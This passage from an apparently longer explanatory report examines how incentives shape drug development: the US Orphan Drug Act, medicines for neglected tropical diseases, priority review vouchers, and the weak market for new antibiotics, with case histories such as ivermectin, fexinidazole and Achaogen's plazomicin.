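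The other incentive is a tax credit for clinical trial costs. It is a form of push funding because companies can claim it even if the drug fails. The credit was 50% until Congress cut it to 25% in the 2017 tax overhaul. The US Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion that year. Companies can also get research grants, advice on designing trials and a waiver of the FDA application fee. The waiver was worth $1 million in 2008, according to The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*.

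The credit can make a drug worth developing, but not if its expected revenue is too low. Suppose a drug's only cost is $100 million for trials. With a 50% credit, the company pays $50 million, so it will develop a drug with an expected revenue of $60 million. With a 25% credit, it pays $75 million and won't develop it. If the expected revenue is only $20 million, the company won't develop the drug under either credit.

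### More trials, more drugs and longer lives

In the decade before the Act, the FDA approved ten drugs for rare diseases. Between 2006 and 2015 it approved 274. Half of all the orphan drugs it has approved were the first of their kind. The increase in approvals is large, but genetics and the American drug market also changed a great deal over those years. The FDA granted orphan status, which a drug can receive while it is still in development, to fewer than 100 drugs a year until scientists finished mapping the human genome in 2003. In 2017 it granted it to 476, though the incentives had hardly changed.

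*Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) provides a better test by tracking new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. Yin found that the Act led to a large and lasting increase in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but a one-time addition to the stock of drugs for the rarest.

In an earlier draft, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon diseases that each had more than 200,000 patients, from 1981 to 1994. He estimated that the Act raised the number of new trials for rare diseases by 68% on average, nearly tripling it in the first three years before the effect fell by more than half. As with the vaccines, companies seem to have started with projects they had already shelved.

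Trials for diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients roughly doubled at first and then fell back, while the increase for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients was larger and lasted. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out that both groups had responded alike, but the pattern is what the tax example predicts. Yin had only three years of data from before the law changed, which makes it harder to know what the trend in trials would have been without the change.

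Yin reasons that a tax credit does little for the smallest markets because it lowers a drugmaker's costs without raising what the drug will earn. In 2009, Japan instead increased potential revenue by cutting what patients had to pay for the treatment of some additional rare diseases. The economists Iizuka and Uchida found that company-run trials rose by as much as 181% for diseases covered by the policy, according to a summary of their study on the blog Healthcare Economist.

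Trials and approvals matter only if patients benefit. In *Does Misery Love Company?*, Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2003) observed that people with common diseases are more likely to take a drug for their condition, and tend to live longer, than people with rare ones. After the Act, drug use and longevity grew faster among people with rare diseases, and faster still where patients used many orphan drugs. In the 2009 version of the study, they concluded that the Act appears to have weakened the link between market size and patient welfare.

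This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the increase in trials. Companies choose diseases they think they can treat, and patients with those diseases might also have gained from better diagnosis or hospital care. Still, the drugs very likely made some difference, because many were the first treatment of their kind.

### Prices, and drugs that would have come anyway

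The most obvious complaint about orphan drugs is their price. In 2015 the median American price was nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Soliris, which treats a very rare blood disease, cost about $440,000. Insurers often pay because there is no alternative, because refusing a sick patient looks terrible, and because a drug with few users adds little to their total bill.

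But hundreds of such drugs together cost a lot. Bagley and colleagues found that, in claims from one large American insurer, orphan drugs rose from 7% of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 to 21% in 2006–2016. Competition does little to bring prices down later. About half of other drugs eventually face a generic competitor, compared with 27% of orphan drugs, because a market with 1,000 patients is seldom worth entering, so the original maker can keep its monopoly long after its patents and exclusivity have expired.

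High prices make it less likely that a drug was developed because of the Act. When the Act was the reason, its defenders have a strong argument that an expensive drug is better than no drug. But Vertex earned $700 million in 2016 from Kalydeco, which it developed for a mutation found in only 4% to 5% of people with cystic fibrosis, a disease that affects about 30,000 Americans. A company that expects to earn this much has a good reason to develop a drug without a tax credit. Bagley and colleagues conclude that ordinary profit is increasingly likely to be enough for many orphan drugs, so the Act may often reward companies for developing drugs they would have developed anyway.

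Tim Coté, who ran the FDA office that administers the Act, told The Scientist that many drugs would never have existed without its incentives. He was defending his own programme, but Bagley and colleagues agree that companies would develop fewer orphan drugs without it. The dispute is about how many fewer. Yin's figures end in 1994, before prices reached their current level, so they can't settle this for today's drugs. The Act seems to have had a large effect in its first decade and probably has a smaller one, per dollar of subsidy, now.

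Some companies have used the Act to raise the prices of old drugs. Doctors had used amifampridine for decades to treat two rare diseases of the nerves and muscles before two companies put it through formal trials, won orphan approval in the EU and raised the price from $1,600 to $60,000 a year. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of commercial abuses of the law, lists at least 14 discontinued products that companies brought back as orphan drugs. It proposes regulating prices and making companies repay subsidies on very profitable drugs, but would keep the seven years of exclusivity.

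### Common diseases sliced into rare ones

A company can also qualify by dividing a common disease into smaller ones. If a cancer has 300,000 patients and a third of them have a certain mutation, a drug for that third has only 100,000 potential patients. Critics call this salami slicing. Doctors at Johns Hopkins University have argued that companies could fit almost any cancer drug into an orphan category this way. The leukaemia drug Gleevec has seven orphan approvals.

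A narrow disease category can be medically justified, because some drugs work only in patients with a particular mutation. Yin tried to distinguish these cases from those in which companies divided a disease to qualify for the Act's incentives. If companies were simply targeting their drugs better, they should have divided rare diseases as readily as common ones. But they seldom divided diseases that already qualified, and they most often divided diseases with slightly more than 200,000 patients. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the official number of patients could explain. In his 2006 draft, Yin estimated that about a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for artificial subdivisions. He also estimated that at least a tenth of the Act's apparent effect came from relabelling trials that companies would have run anyway.

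Bagley and colleagues tracked Humira, an arthritis drug that was then the best-selling drug in the United States, after it won orphan approvals. Its approvals for a rare form of childhood arthritis and for Crohn's disease in children hardly changed its use among those patients. Doctors may already have been prescribing it for them, in which case they learned little from the trials. But after Humira was approved for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, annual spending on it for patients with that disease rose from $1.75 million to more than $10 million in the insurer's data. That approval probably helped people, although the company might have sought it without the Act.

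If Yin's estimate of a quarter is right, three-quarters of the extra trials were for genuinely rare diseases. That is a fairly good result for a subsidy that companies have a strong incentive to exploit. The share may well have fallen since 1994, because genetic tests now make it much easier to define a small group of patients.

### The diseases left over

The new drugs are spread very unevenly across diseases. Rare cancers account for most of the growth in approvals, partly because cancer researchers can identify the mutations that drive a tumour and design drugs against them. Of the 1,023 rare diseases that Yin followed, 61 had at least one new drug trial in the three years before the law changed, and 226 had one in the 11 years after. Nearly four-fifths of the diseases had none in those 11 years.

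Two FDA researchers, Fermaglich and Miller, reported in 2023 that the FDA had approved orphan drugs for 392 rare diseases in the Act's first 40 years, through the end of 2022. That is between 5% and 6% of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases. The percentage is approximate, because lists of rare diseases vary in length and an approved drug may relieve one symptom without stopping the disease. It also gives each disease equal weight, although some have 150,000 patients and others a few dozen. Even so, most rare diseases clearly have no approved treatment.

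Some of this clustering is reasonable. A company that tests drugs for diseases nobody understands will mostly waste its own money and the public's. But the Act's tax credit pays for trials, which come after researchers have found a target for the drug. The vaccine policies Finkelstein studied had no clear effect on earlier-stage research either. For diseases without a known mechanism, rewards for finished drugs probably won't help until grants have funded the basic science.

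Lawmakers have recently changed the rewards for orphan drugs again. Since 2022 Medicare has been able to negotiate the prices of some drugs, with an exemption for drugs that treat only one rare disease. That limit gave companies a reason not to test an orphan drug on a second disease. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended the exemption to drugs that treat several rare diseases and nothing else, starting with the prices that take effect in 2028. The change removes the deterrent for rare diseases, but it also protects high prices on drugs that may already be very profitable.

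In February 2026 Congress narrowed the exclusivity. A federal court had ruled in 2021, in a case about amifampridine, that exclusivity covers every use of a drug for a rare disease. Under the new law it covers only the approved use. For instance, if the first company tested the drug only in adults, a rival can seek approval for children. The law also renewed priority review vouchers for rare childhood diseases, which entitle a company to a faster FDA review of another drug. In the EU, where orphan drugs have had ten years of exclusivity since 2000, negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to allow up to 11 years for drugs that treat rare diseases with no existing treatment. The EU change comes closer to rewarding companies for helping the patients whom the earlier incentives missed.

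In 1982, companies mostly did not develop drugs for rare diseases on their own. They responded when Congress made small markets pay better through the Orphan Drug Act, especially where the market was already close to profitable and scientists already knew what to target. The Act also relied on insurers able to pay $100,000 a year, which American patients with rare diseases usually have. Because the Act is now existing policy, the drugs it brings about are part of the default outcome, and someone who looked only at today's market might conclude that companies develop them without deliberate effort by government.

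## Counts of new medicines for neglected tropical diseases

Like the patients with the hypothetical disease B, people with neglected tropical diseases are numerous, but most are poor and have no insurer to pay orphan-drug prices. If companies follow expected revenue, they will have developed few new medicines for these diseases, and researchers have tested this prediction by counting them.

The World Health Organization (WHO) classes more than 20 conditions as neglected tropical diseases, including river blindness, sleeping sickness, leprosy, dengue and snakebite. According to WHO's *Brief outline*, they affect about 1 billion people. About 1.4 billion people needed treatment or some other intervention at the end of 2024. This number is larger because health workers often treat whole communities to stop a parasite from spreading. The diseases disable far more people than they kill. Human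 Progress (2025), reposting a WHO summary, gives 119,000 deaths in 2021 and 14.1 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to early death or disability.

Malaria and tuberculosis are not on WHO's list, though each kills several times as many people as all the listed diseases together. They have their own international programmes and budgets, but tallies of new medicines often include them, partly because their patients are also mostly poor, so companies face the same problem. Another reason is that the most influential count came out in 2002, whereas WHO brought its work on the listed diseases into a single programme only in 2005, as allAfrica's *Global Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Continues Despite Challenges* notes. Below, "neglected diseases", without "tropical", means this wider group.

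### Four decades of approvals

*Drug development for neglected diseases* (Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues, 2002) counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that regulators had not approved before. Companies brought 1,393 of them to market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16, or 1.1%, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which then caused about 12% of the world's disease burden.

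The figure of 16 is probably too low. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the count with the same method and found 32. They also found that five of the original 16 had not been approved in those years. But even 32 drugs would be 2.3% of the total.

Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, covered the next 12 years and used broader definitions, including 49 diseases and counting vaccines, new combinations and new uses of old drugs as well as new chemical entities. Of 850 new products, 37 were for neglected diseases. These included four of the 336 new chemical entities, three for malaria and one for diarrhoea caused by parasites. The 49 diseases made up 10.5% of the global disease burden. Cancer made up 5%, and there were 81 new chemical entities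 for cancer, about 40 times as many per DALY as for the neglected diseases.

Sullivan (2025), in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, reports that since 2008 the FDA has approved 13 new medicines for malaria, tuberculosis and the diseases on WHO's list, compared with more than 1,000 new chemical entities for everything else. The second number looks a little high, because *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counts 583 novel FDA approvals from 2013 to 2023, a rate that would give about 900 between 2008 and 2024. Using 900 instead hardly changes the share of approvals for these diseases, which would be 1.4%.

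| Count | Years | What the researchers counted | For neglected diseases | Share of all | Share of disease burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouiller and colleagues | 1975–1999 | New chemical entities | 16 of 1,393 | 1.1% | About 12% |
| Pedrique and colleagues | 2000–2011 | New chemical entities | 4 of 336 | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Pedrique and colleagues | 2000–2011 | All new products | 37 of 850 | 4.4% | 10.5% |
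| Pedrique and colleagues, WHO's list only | 2000–2011 | All new products | 5 of 850 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Sullivan | Since 2008 | New medicines approved by the FDA | 13, against over 1,000 others | About 1.3% | About 6% in 2004 |

The row for WHO's list alone shows that the listed diseases received about half the products that their burden would suggest, while malaria, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal diseases received about a third. Most of the gap between products and burden therefore comes from diseases that are not on the list. But all five products for listed diseases were new uses or versions of old drugs, and they covered only three of the 17 diseases then on the list.

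Companies did more in the early period than one might expect from the low totals. Using a broader count, Cohen and colleagues also found 46 approvals from 1975 to 1999 and 26 from 2000 to May 2009. Private companies had paid for the clinical development of 38 products in the first group (1.5 a year) and 12 in the second (1.3 a year). Partnerships between public bodies and companies accounted for seven products in the first group (about 0.3 a year) and 12 in the second (1.3 a year), so nearly all of the improvement after 1999 came from the partnerships. The later group is a weak sample because ten of its 26 products were HIV drugs newly approved for children.

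### Reading the counts with care

A disease with 10% of the burden should not necessarily receive 10% of new drugs. Diarrhoeal diseases made up almost half of the neglected burden that Pedrique and colleagues measured, and clean water and cheap rehydration salts prevent most deaths from them wherever people can get both. Guinea worm disease has no drug, yet it now affects fewer than 100 people a year because villagers learned to filter their water. Of the 49 diseases, 11 had no serious gap that new research needed to fill, 25 had a gap and some clinical trials under way, and 13 had a gap and no trials. The 13 included Buruli ulcer and mycetoma, which destroy skin and flesh. This count of 13 is better evidence of neglect than any percentage, although three of the researchers worked for an organization that raises money to develop such drugs.

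Counts also give a breakthrough and a minor variation equal weight. Adjusting for this makes the neglected diseases look better served. *The role of NGOs in global health research for development* summarizes a finding that all the new drugs for neglected diseases from 1975–1999 brought a clear benefit, while two-thirds of other new drugs added little to existing ones. In the later period, WHO put 48% of the new drugs for neglected diseases on its list of essential medicines, compared with 4% of other new drugs. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the list favours cheap treatments for infections.

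Scientific difficulty explains some of the shortage. Tuberculosis and malaria received similar research funding in the 2000s, but by May 2009 malaria had 11 new products and tuberculosis had none. Tuberculosis drugs take longer to test, and three new ones arrived later. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because companies sometimes had a promising compound and didn't develop it. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* (Malan, Lasseur and colleagues, 2024) used WHO's register of drug names, which companies apply to early in human testing. Moxidectin, approved in 2018, was the newest drug against parasitic worms to reach patients, but its name dates from around 1990 and vets had used it for decades.

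Some counts are much larger. Policy Cures Research counts 183 products for neglected diseases approved between 1999 and 2023, nearly two-thirds of them in the last ten years. Its total includes diagnostic tests, mosquito control products and drugs for hepatitis C. Patients in poor countries do benefit from commercial research when they share a disease with people who can pay. Companies developed the hepatitis C drugs, which cure the disease, for buyers in rich countries, where it is common. Egypt then used them to bring down one of the highest infection rates in the world.

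### Who pays for the research

In 1999 the world spent less than $70 million on drug research for malaria, tuberculosis, leishmaniasis and sleeping sickness combined. Since 2007 the annual G-FINDER survey has asked governments, foundations and companies what they spend on research into neglected diseases. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports the survey's total for 2023 as $4.17 billion, including HIV research aimed at poor countries. That was nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Governments supplied 63%, their lowest share on record. The Gates Foundation supplied 83% of the philanthropic money, so a change in its plans could end whole lines of research.

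Sullivan calculates that HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received $2.9 billion of the 2023 total, leaving a little over $1 billion. He treats the remainder as funding for the diseases on WHO's list, but the survey also covers other diseases, such as typhoid and cholera, so the listed diseases received less than that.

Companies contributed $580 million to research on neglected diseases in 2021, about 14% of that year's total, according to *Profits First, Health Second*, a commentary critical of the industry. In the same year they spent $35.3 billion on orphan diseases, about 60 times as much, although fewer people have them. This comparison is close to a direct test of how willingness to pay affects research, because both groups of diseases pose many hard scientific problems but only orphan diseases have well-insured patients.

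PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* reports that funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third annual decline in a row. These declines came before the United States' aid agency, USAID, closed in 2025. USAID had helped pay for bedaquiline, one of the three new tuberculosis drugs. Aid for treating people with the listed diseases had already shrunk by 41% between 2018 and 2023, according to ReliefWeb.

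### Ivermectin, a drug for cattle

Ivermectin shows how much good a commercial drug can do for people outside its intended market. In the early 1970s Satoshi Ōmura, a microbiologist at the Kitasato Institute in Tokyo, collected soil bacteria and sent the promising ones to the American company Merck. In 1975 William Campbell's group at Merck found that one culture killed worms in mice. Merck's chemists improved the active compound to make ivermectin, which the company began selling for livestock in 1981. It became the best-selling animal drug in the world.

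Campbell had noticed that ivermectin also killed a worm in horses closely related to the one that causes river blindness. Blackflies spread the human worm, whose larvae cause severe itching and can blind people. Merck's managers knew that the patients, mostly villagers in Africa, could not pay for the drug. They approved human trials anyway, and the first began in Senegal in 1981. A single dose cleared most of the larvae for months.

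French regulators approved the human version of ivermectin in 1987. Merck looked for governments or aid agencies to buy it but found none. That October, the company announced that it would give the drug away for river blindness, as much as needed for as long as needed. It later extended the offer to lymphatic filariasis, which causes grossly swollen limbs. In 2013 Colombia became the first country to eliminate river blindness, and in 2025 Niger became the first in Africa.

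The market for animal drugs paid for the discovery and the factories. It did not pay for the human trials or the free tablets, which Merck's managers chose to provide, or for the health workers who took the tablets to remote villages every year. Merck would very likely have had no drug to donate without its livestock business. But if it had not donated the drug, people might have continued to go blind in regions where cattle were being treated.

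Moxidectin suggests what happens by default. Like ivermectin, it is also used in animals, and it suppresses the river blindness worm for longer. No large company took it through to approval for people. A small nonprofit company that Sullivan founded did so in 2018, working with WHO, about 28 years after the drug was named. Ivermectin was already available free, which made moxidectin less urgent, so the delay did less harm than it might have.

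### Sleeping sickness and a nonprofit developer

Tsetse flies spread the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. Once the parasite reaches the brain, patients become confused, sleep at odd hours and, without treatment, nearly always die. For decades the usual drug at that stage was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound from the 1940s that killed about one in 20 of the patients who received it.

A safer drug, eflornithine, began as a cancer treatment and won approval for sleeping sickness in 1990. Its maker stopped producing it a few years later because the patients were too poor to buy it. Production resumed in 2001 after a campaign by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and WHO. By then another company was selling the same compound in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair.

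In 2003 Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit that develops drugs with partners instead of running its own laboratories. Its first advance against sleeping sickness came in 2009, a combination of eflornithine and nifurtimox, an old drug for Chagas disease. The combination cut the number of infusions from 56 to 14, but patients still had to be treated in a hospital.

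DNDi also searched for abandoned compounds that might work as pills. One was fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had dropped in the 1980s. DNDi took it up in 2005 and in 2009 partnered with Sanofi, which had absorbed Hoechst's drug business. Between 2012 and 2016 they tested it against the infusions in 394 patients with late-stage disease. Treatment succeeded in 91% of those who took the pills and 98% of those who had the infusions. Doctors accepted the lower rate for most patients because a ten-day course of pills can reach villages that have no hospital. European regulators endorsed the drug in November 2018.

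Fexinidazole cost DNDi about €55 million, far less than the accounting estimates of $800 million to $1 billion for developing a new drug that Dubois and colleagues cited. The figures are not really comparable, because Hoechst had already discovered the compound, Sanofi bore some of the expense, and DNDi's figure leaves out failed projects. But €55 million was still too much to recover from sales. At 1,000 cases a year, recovering it over a decade would take €5,500 per patient, in a region where output per person is about $2,000 a year.

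Acoziborole, DNDi's next drug, is even easier to use because patients take it once. Small American biotechnology companies found the compound while working on a new class of boron-based drugs, and DNDi paid for its development. In a trial with 208 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea, treatment succeeded in 95% of those with late-stage disease. The trial had no comparison group because too few patients were left to fill one. *The pipeline for drugs for control and elimination of neglected tropical diseases* (Pfarr, Krome and colleagues, 2023) includes acoziborole in its review of drugs on the way to registration.

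WHO reports that recorded cases of sleeping sickness fell by 98% between 1999 and 2024. Most of the decline came before the new pills. Cases had already dropped from about 38,000 in 1998 to fewer than 1,000 in 2018, the year regulators first endorsed fexinidazole, mostly because mobile teams tested whole villages and Sanofi and Bayer donated older drugs. The new pills matter more for eliminating the disease, because they let a nurse treat the last scattered cases where they occur.

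DNDi says on its website that companies very rarely invest in research on these diseases unless a nonprofit partner gets them started. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Pedrique and colleagues found the same pattern in the trials under way at the end of 2011. Nonprofits were sponsoring all three new chemical entities then in trials for diseases on WHO's list. Large companies had concentrated on malaria, rotavirus and Japanese encephalitis, which had many patients or some prospect of sales.

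The first malaria vaccine took longer to develop than any of these drugs. The British company GSK began work on RTS,S in the 1980s with the US Army, which wanted to protect soldiers, and later relied on money from the Gates Foundation to test it in African children. WHO recommended it for wide use in 2021. A second vaccine, R21, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, followed in 2023. Policy Cures Research reports that in a pilot programme in three African countries, deaths among children in the eligible age group fell by 13% where RTS,S was offered. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of children a year, so a vaccine that took less than three decades to develop could have saved many lives, though malaria parasites are exceptionally hard to vaccinate against.

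### Priority review vouchers

The United States has tried to encourage companies to do this work with a reward that requires no money from the government's budget. Under a 2007 law, a company that wins FDA approval for a new drug or vaccine against a listed tropical disease receives a priority review voucher, which it can use or sell. The holder can have the FDA review a different product, for any condition, with a target of six months instead of ten. The voucher awarded for moxidectin, for example, went to Novo Nordisk, which used it for the diabetes pill Rybelsus. For a drug that will earn $1.5 billion a year, four extra months on the market under patent are worth about $500 million in sales.

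Knight Therapeutics sold a tropical voucher to Gilead for $125 million in 2014, and the maker of a cholera vaccine later sold one for $290 million. Congress had also created similar vouchers for rare childhood diseases, and in 2016 it added another kind for defences against biological and other attacks. As supply grew, the price fell from a peak of about $350 million to around $100 million. It has since recovered somewhat. Bavarian Nordic sold a tropical voucher for $160 million in June 2025, and Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA seeks permanent future for rare pediatric priority review vouchers* reports a sale at $200 million in January 2026.

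*Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* (Kerr, Henry and Miller, 2018), written by three FDA employees, found a large rise in research after the voucher law passed. For diseases with at least 10 million cases a year, companies and their partners started an average of 21 development programmes a year from 2000 to 2006 and 53 a year over the next decade. For rarer diseases, the number rose from two to 12. But research on other infectious diseases also rose at about the same time, and donors were spending more, so Kerr and colleagues could not firmly credit the voucher.

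Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*, tried to remove such general trends. They compared eligible diseases with ineligible ones before and after the law, then checked whether the gap changed more in the American trial registry than in registries elsewhere, because a trial counts towards a voucher only if the sponsor enters it in the American one. They found a small positive effect that could easily have been chance. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, especially as the ineligible diseases were heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke, where research may follow different trends. A 2020 review by the US Government Accountability Office, *Priority Review Vouchers*, likewise found that the few existing studies showed little or no effect.

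A rough calculation shows why the effect might be small. About 12% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, so at a price of $100 million, a voucher is worth about $12 million to a company starting those trials, and less after accounting for the years of waiting. That amount rarely pays for much research. But for a drug that already works and lacks only American approval, the chance of success is close to 100% and the remaining cost is small.

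Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*, examined all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded up to 2024. About half went to products that patients elsewhere were already using. Doctors in Latin America had prescribed benznidazole for Chagas disease since 1971, and the FDA approved it in 2017. Knight earned $125 million by submitting existing studies of miltefosine, a leishmaniasis drug that India had approved in 2002. Afterwards, a course cost about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan, and shortages continued in the countries that needed it most. Because of approvals like these, recent FDA counts overstate how many of the drugs are new.

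The programme has probably helped in a few cases. Malan and colleagues think the vouchers helped bring moxidectin and the malaria drug tafenoquine to market, both old compounds that needed costly trials. The programme has done little for the diseases with the weakest prospects. In *The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulatory response*, Mukherjee (2023) found that no vouchers had been awarded for 18 of the 27 eligible diseases, including trachoma, Buruli ulcer and schistosomiasis, a worm infection.

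Goh and colleagues would prefer Congress to repeal the programme. Failing that, they would exclude drugs with a long history of use abroad and require companies to register their products in affected countries at affordable prices. FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment Again* (2025) explains that the tropical voucher programme has no expiry date. The voucher programme for rare childhood diseases lapsed in December 2024. In February 2026 Congress extended it to September 2029, according to Spencer Fane's *Congress Extends Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program Through 2029* (2026). Most vouchers come from that programme, so the extension will tend to hold down the price companies can get for tropical vouchers.

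## Case histories of antibiotic makers and of new ways to pay them

Poverty explains much of the shortage of drugs for neglected tropical diseases, but it can't explain why companies develop so few new antibiotics. Patients with drug-resistant infections in rich countries usually have public or private insurance, and some of them will die without an effective drug. Yet most large companies have left the field. In 1990, 18 large drug companies were working on new antibiotics, but in 2020 only six still had a dedicated team, according to *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Evans, Meyer and Conti, 2024).

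Sales figures help explain the decision. Antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020 earned a median of $16 million a year worldwide, while Humira, the arthritis drug, averaged about $6 billion a year in its first decade.

### A drug that doctors try not to use

Each time a patient takes an antibiotic, the drug kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply. Doctors and hospitals therefore try to preserve a new antibiotic's effectiveness by reserving it for patients whom the older ones can't cure, a practice called stewardship. As a result, an antibiotic that works when all others have failed may sell very little, even though in most markets a better product sells more.

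When doctors do prescribe a new antibiotic, the course usually lasts three days to three weeks, whereas someone with diabetes may take a drug for life. Old generic antibiotics are cheap and still cure most infections, so insurers prefer them. Many new antibiotics are for hospital patients, and insurers often pay hospitals a fixed sum for a patient's whole stay. Suppose a hospital receives $12,000 for a stay that costs it $11,000 before antibiotics. It keeps $900 if it uses a $100 generic and loses $3,000 if it uses a new drug that costs $4,000.

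These payments also leave out the value of having a drug ready. Surgeons and cancer doctors can take more risks with infection if they know they could treat it, and a hospital with an unused antibiotic in its pharmacy is better prepared for an outbreak. A town pays its firefighters in years without fires for the same reason, but hospitals pay for antibiotics by the dose. Much of a new antibiotic's use may also come decades later, when bacteria have become resistant to older drugs. By then its patent will have expired, so other companies can sell it.

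Evans and colleagues think revenue is the only problem. Antibiotic trials are short and simple compared with those for other drugs, and tests in infected animals predict results in people fairly well. Investors accept longer waits and higher costs in other fields, but they put less than $200 million a year into antibiotic start-ups, compared with $6.4 billion into cancer start-ups in 2021.

### Deaths from resistance and drugs in trials

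In the latest worldwide estimate, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, a large international research group estimated that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played some part in 4.71 million. The smaller figure covers people who would have lived if the same bacteria had responded to drugs, while the larger includes everyone whose death a resistant infection contributed to.

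National figures also depend on the definition. *The PASTEUR Act*, a bill summary from Representative Buddy Carter's office, gives a figure of more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British members of parliament, says resistance contributes to 35,200 deaths a year in the UK. The United States has about five times as many people, so the British figure almost certainly uses a much broader definition.

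A widely quoted forecast from 2014 put deaths from resistance at 10 million a year by 2050, but the *Lancet* group expects resistance to cause about 1.9 million directly that year. Darrow and Powers, two critics of large rewards for antibiotics, point out in *Antimicrobial Resistance* that the worst predictions have not come true so far. They cite American veterans' hospitals, where resistance in an important group of bacteria fell or held steady between 2011 and 2020. But the UK Health Security Agency's more recent *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports that resistance is still getting worse in Britain. Even if deaths stayed at their present level, resistance would be one of the world's larger health problems.

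WHO counted 90 antibacterial treatments in human trials in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier, and considered only 15 of them innovative. About 6,000 trials were testing cancer drugs when Evans and colleagues wrote. One drug can have many trials, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in effort is very large.

### Achaogen and plazomicin

Achaogen, a small Californian company, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, an injected antibiotic for bacteria that resist most other drugs. The US government supported the work with push funding, through contracts worth up to $124 million. Achaogen raised another $72 million when it went public in 2014, and by 2017 investors valued it at more than $1 billion.

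In June 2018 the FDA approved plazomicin for complicated urinary tract infections. In a trial of 609 patients, it had worked about as well as an established drug. But the FDA refused to approve it for bloodstream infections, which are much more dangerous. That approval would have given hospitals a stronger reason to buy it. Achaogen, the drug's maker, had tried to test it in patients with serious infections that resisted carbapenems, a class of drugs that doctors usually save for difficult cases, but stopped the trial early after enrolling only 39 people. Among the 37 with confirmed resistant infections, 4 of the 17 who received plazomicin died or had serious complications within 28 days, compared with 10 of the 20 who received an older drug. The result was promising, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

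The company then had to pay for manufacturing, a sales force and further studies. Darrow and Powers cite a report that plazomicin had earned less than $1 million since its launch. In April 2019, ten months after the approval, Achaogen filed for bankruptcy. Buyers paid about $16 million for its assets. That summer WHO added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines.

The drug survived the bankruptcy. Cipla, an Indian company, bought most of the rights and could make do with modest sales because it had not paid for the research. American patients therefore lost less than one might expect. The bankruptcy probably did more harm by discouraging investment in new drugs, since investors had seen a company succeed at the science, win approval and still lose nearly all its shareholders' money.

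### Merck, and what company failures can prove

Merck is withdrawing an antibiotic from the US market, even though large companies should be harder to drive out because they can spread their costs over many products. *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the company will stop making and selling the drug, Recarbrio, in the United States. The FDA first approved it in 2019 for adults with few or no other options. Merck then did the further research needed to win approval for children, which came in 2025. The company says the withdrawal followed a review of its products and had nothing to do with safety.

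Experts quoted by CIDRAP disagree about what went wrong. Henry Skinner, who runs an industry-backed fund that invests in antibiotic companies, blames a market in which useful drugs go unused. Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer of a large Los Angeles hospital, says that Recarbrio hardly differed from several rivals and "was never going to be used". Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University says that doctors have other drugs for most of the infections Recarbrio treats, but will miss it for some cases of *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is especially hard to kill.

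A bankruptcy alone does little to show whether a company failed because its market was broken or because its product was poor. Achaogen might have lasted longer with a larger trial or a smaller sales force. The two cases do show that regulatory approval and a serious medical need are not enough to keep an antibiotic profitable, though they can't show how often such drugs become unprofitable.

Broader counts add a little evidence. Evans and colleagues report that of 12 antibiotic companies that went public over a decade, only five were still active. Small biotechnology companies often fail in other fields too, so this count would be more informative with a comparison group. The low median sales are better evidence because they include drugs from companies that survived. They show that new antibiotics earn little, but not that those drugs deserved to earn more.

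### How large a payment would have to be

Evans and colleagues estimate the reward that would persuade private investors to develop one new antibiotic. Their model takes the cost, length and success rate of each stage of development from earlier studies. If four in five drugs pass the last stage, a company must bring 1.25 drugs to that stage for each approval, so the model multiplies that stage's cost by 1.25. It then calculates the yearly return investors would earn if a government paid a fixed amount for ten years after approval.

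| Yearly return for investors | Payment per year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| 11% | $260 million | $2.6 billion |
| 18% | $500 million | $5 billion |

The total rises steeply because investors wait so long for their money. At 11% a year, $100 million spent ten years before a payment has to bring back $284 million, and at 18%, $523 million. Evans and colleagues prefer 11%, which is slightly above what drug companies pay for capital. They acknowledge that venture capitalists often look for about 20%, but a guaranteed payment would make the investment less risky.

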